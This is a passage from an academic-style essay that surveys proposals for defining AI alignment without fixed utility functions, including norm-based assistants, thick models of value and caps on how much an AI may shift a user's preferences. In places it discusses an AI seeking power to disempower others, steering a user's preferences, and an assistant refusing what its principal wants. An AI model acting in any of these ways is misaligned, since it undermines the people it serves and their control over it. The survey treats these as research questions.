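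Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with open-ended objectives they are certain about will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. This would be a strong reason to prefer uncertain objectives, but Eckersley offers no proof. More power might help an agent achieve every objective it considers possible, and then uncertainty about which one is right wouldn't stop it from seeking power.

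### Replacing preferences with norms or values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI with standards suited to its role. For a general assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't assume they know for certain what the user wants, respects the user's values as well as immediate requests, and considers other people. When two options are incomparable for the user, a good assistant helps the user make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. They argue that developers already partly do this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they personally want it.

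This handles the choice between the two careers better than the other proposals do. The AI has a definite task, which is to describe the jobs accurately and let the woman decide, and it would be a bad assistant if it did nothing. It still has to learn her preferences, but they no longer need to be complete.

Written norms can be too vague to follow. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a student asking a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to "be helpful" could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. They think preferences have a different defect, because a ranking leaves out the person's reasons. Someone who puts career before relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others.

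Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which specify what counts as a value and how values relate to one another. One method, from Klingefjord and colleagues, uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, such as whether the reply is kind or supportive, instead of recording slogans like "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

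Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, also want a richer account of values. They reviewed 94 widely cited papers on value alignment published from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. They recommend drawing on anthropology, which studies values in particular social situations, but offer no procedure for using such an account to make decisions.

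The main objection is that norms and values can be incommensurable too. If the smoker who wants to quit asks her assistant to order cigarettes, respecting her request is a reason to order them, and respecting her values is a reason to refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that values "can" take priority over requests, which leaves open whether they do here. They also accept that normative premises may conflict without either defeating the other. Eckersley's example is a bigger problem for norms, because each of the four judgments follows from an attractive principle.

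Edelman and colleagues reply that a more comprehensive value can sometimes reconcile two others. Respect for the listener, for instance, might explain when honesty should come before tact. That may work for many conflicts, but there may not be such a value for every one. A norm for resolving conflicts between other norms would help, but it could conflict with another norm too. The proposal therefore leaves gaps in the AI's standards instead of the principal's preferences, though they may be less common there. It also addresses a somewhat different question, since an assistant that meets society's standards might refuse to do what its principal wants.

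### Limiting how an AI changes preferences

None of these proposals fully deals with an AI that changes what its principal wants. Kanwal and Tran would have the AI maximize an estimate of its principal's well-being over time, as long as it doesn't create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper commitments, or make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate. She should also endorse the result when she looks back on it. When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

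They also limit how far and how fast the AI may shift her preferences. Let θₜ stand for her preferences at time t. The AI's influence at that time is the distance between her expected preferences under its policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

Δₜ = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

No Δₜ may exceed a maximum δ, and the sum of all the Δₜ may not exceed a budget B. Suppose the woman's leaning toward teaching would stay at 0 without the AI, and the AI's recommendations move it to 1, 2 and then 3. The differences add up to 6, which exceeds a budget of 5. If the baseline is instead a human careers adviser who would have moved her just as far, the differences are all 0 and the AI meets both limits.

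Because the formula compares averages, it can miss some kinds of influence. An AI that tossed a coin to decide whether to push her strongly toward teaching or carpentry could leave her expected leaning at 0, and so would have no influence by this measure. Comparing the full distribution of possible outcomes would fix this.

Doing nothing also satisfies the influence limit if the baseline is no intervention, so the definition relies on the goal of improving her well-being to rule out idleness. Kanwal and Tran represent that well-being by a single number for each possible course of events. This replaces her utility function with another function that someone must estimate, and if her wants and commitments conflict, whoever estimates it must decide how much each counts. Kanwal and Tran leave the baselines, distances and tolerances open, and accept that alignment remains underdetermined until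 someone decides which changes count as improvements. They also think simpler models may be adequate for AI systems with little influence, which fits the case for approximate matching.

### The case for keeping the original definition

Someone could accept all the evidence against utility functions and still defend the original definition as a deliberate simplification. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject that definition as a general target, call the assumption that people maximize utility "wildly successful" in economics. They also explain that a list of someone's preferences between possible futures would be enormous and would give little guidance about anything not on it, whereas a utility function with a few terms is compact and covers new cases. Even the proposed replacements often still use a single number, as Direct Nash Optimization does when it scores answers.

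Smart and colleagues found that 87% of the papers they reviewed used utility maximization in some form. They object that rational choice theory describes idealized, fictional agents, not real people. But a simplified model can still be useful if its errors are small, so this objection isn't decisive.

A better objection is that economists use utility functions to predict or explain behavior and can check the results against what people do, whereas developers are supposed to check an AI against the definition of alignment. Developers can simplify the model inside the AI as long as they have some other way to tell when the simplification harms the AI's principal. If the definition contains the same simplification, they lose that check. Suppose developers assume that the woman slightly prefers teaching, and their AI steers her toward it. They would call the AI aligned because it matches the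 utility function they assigned to her. If she comes to love teaching as a result, her later choices will seem to confirm their assumption.
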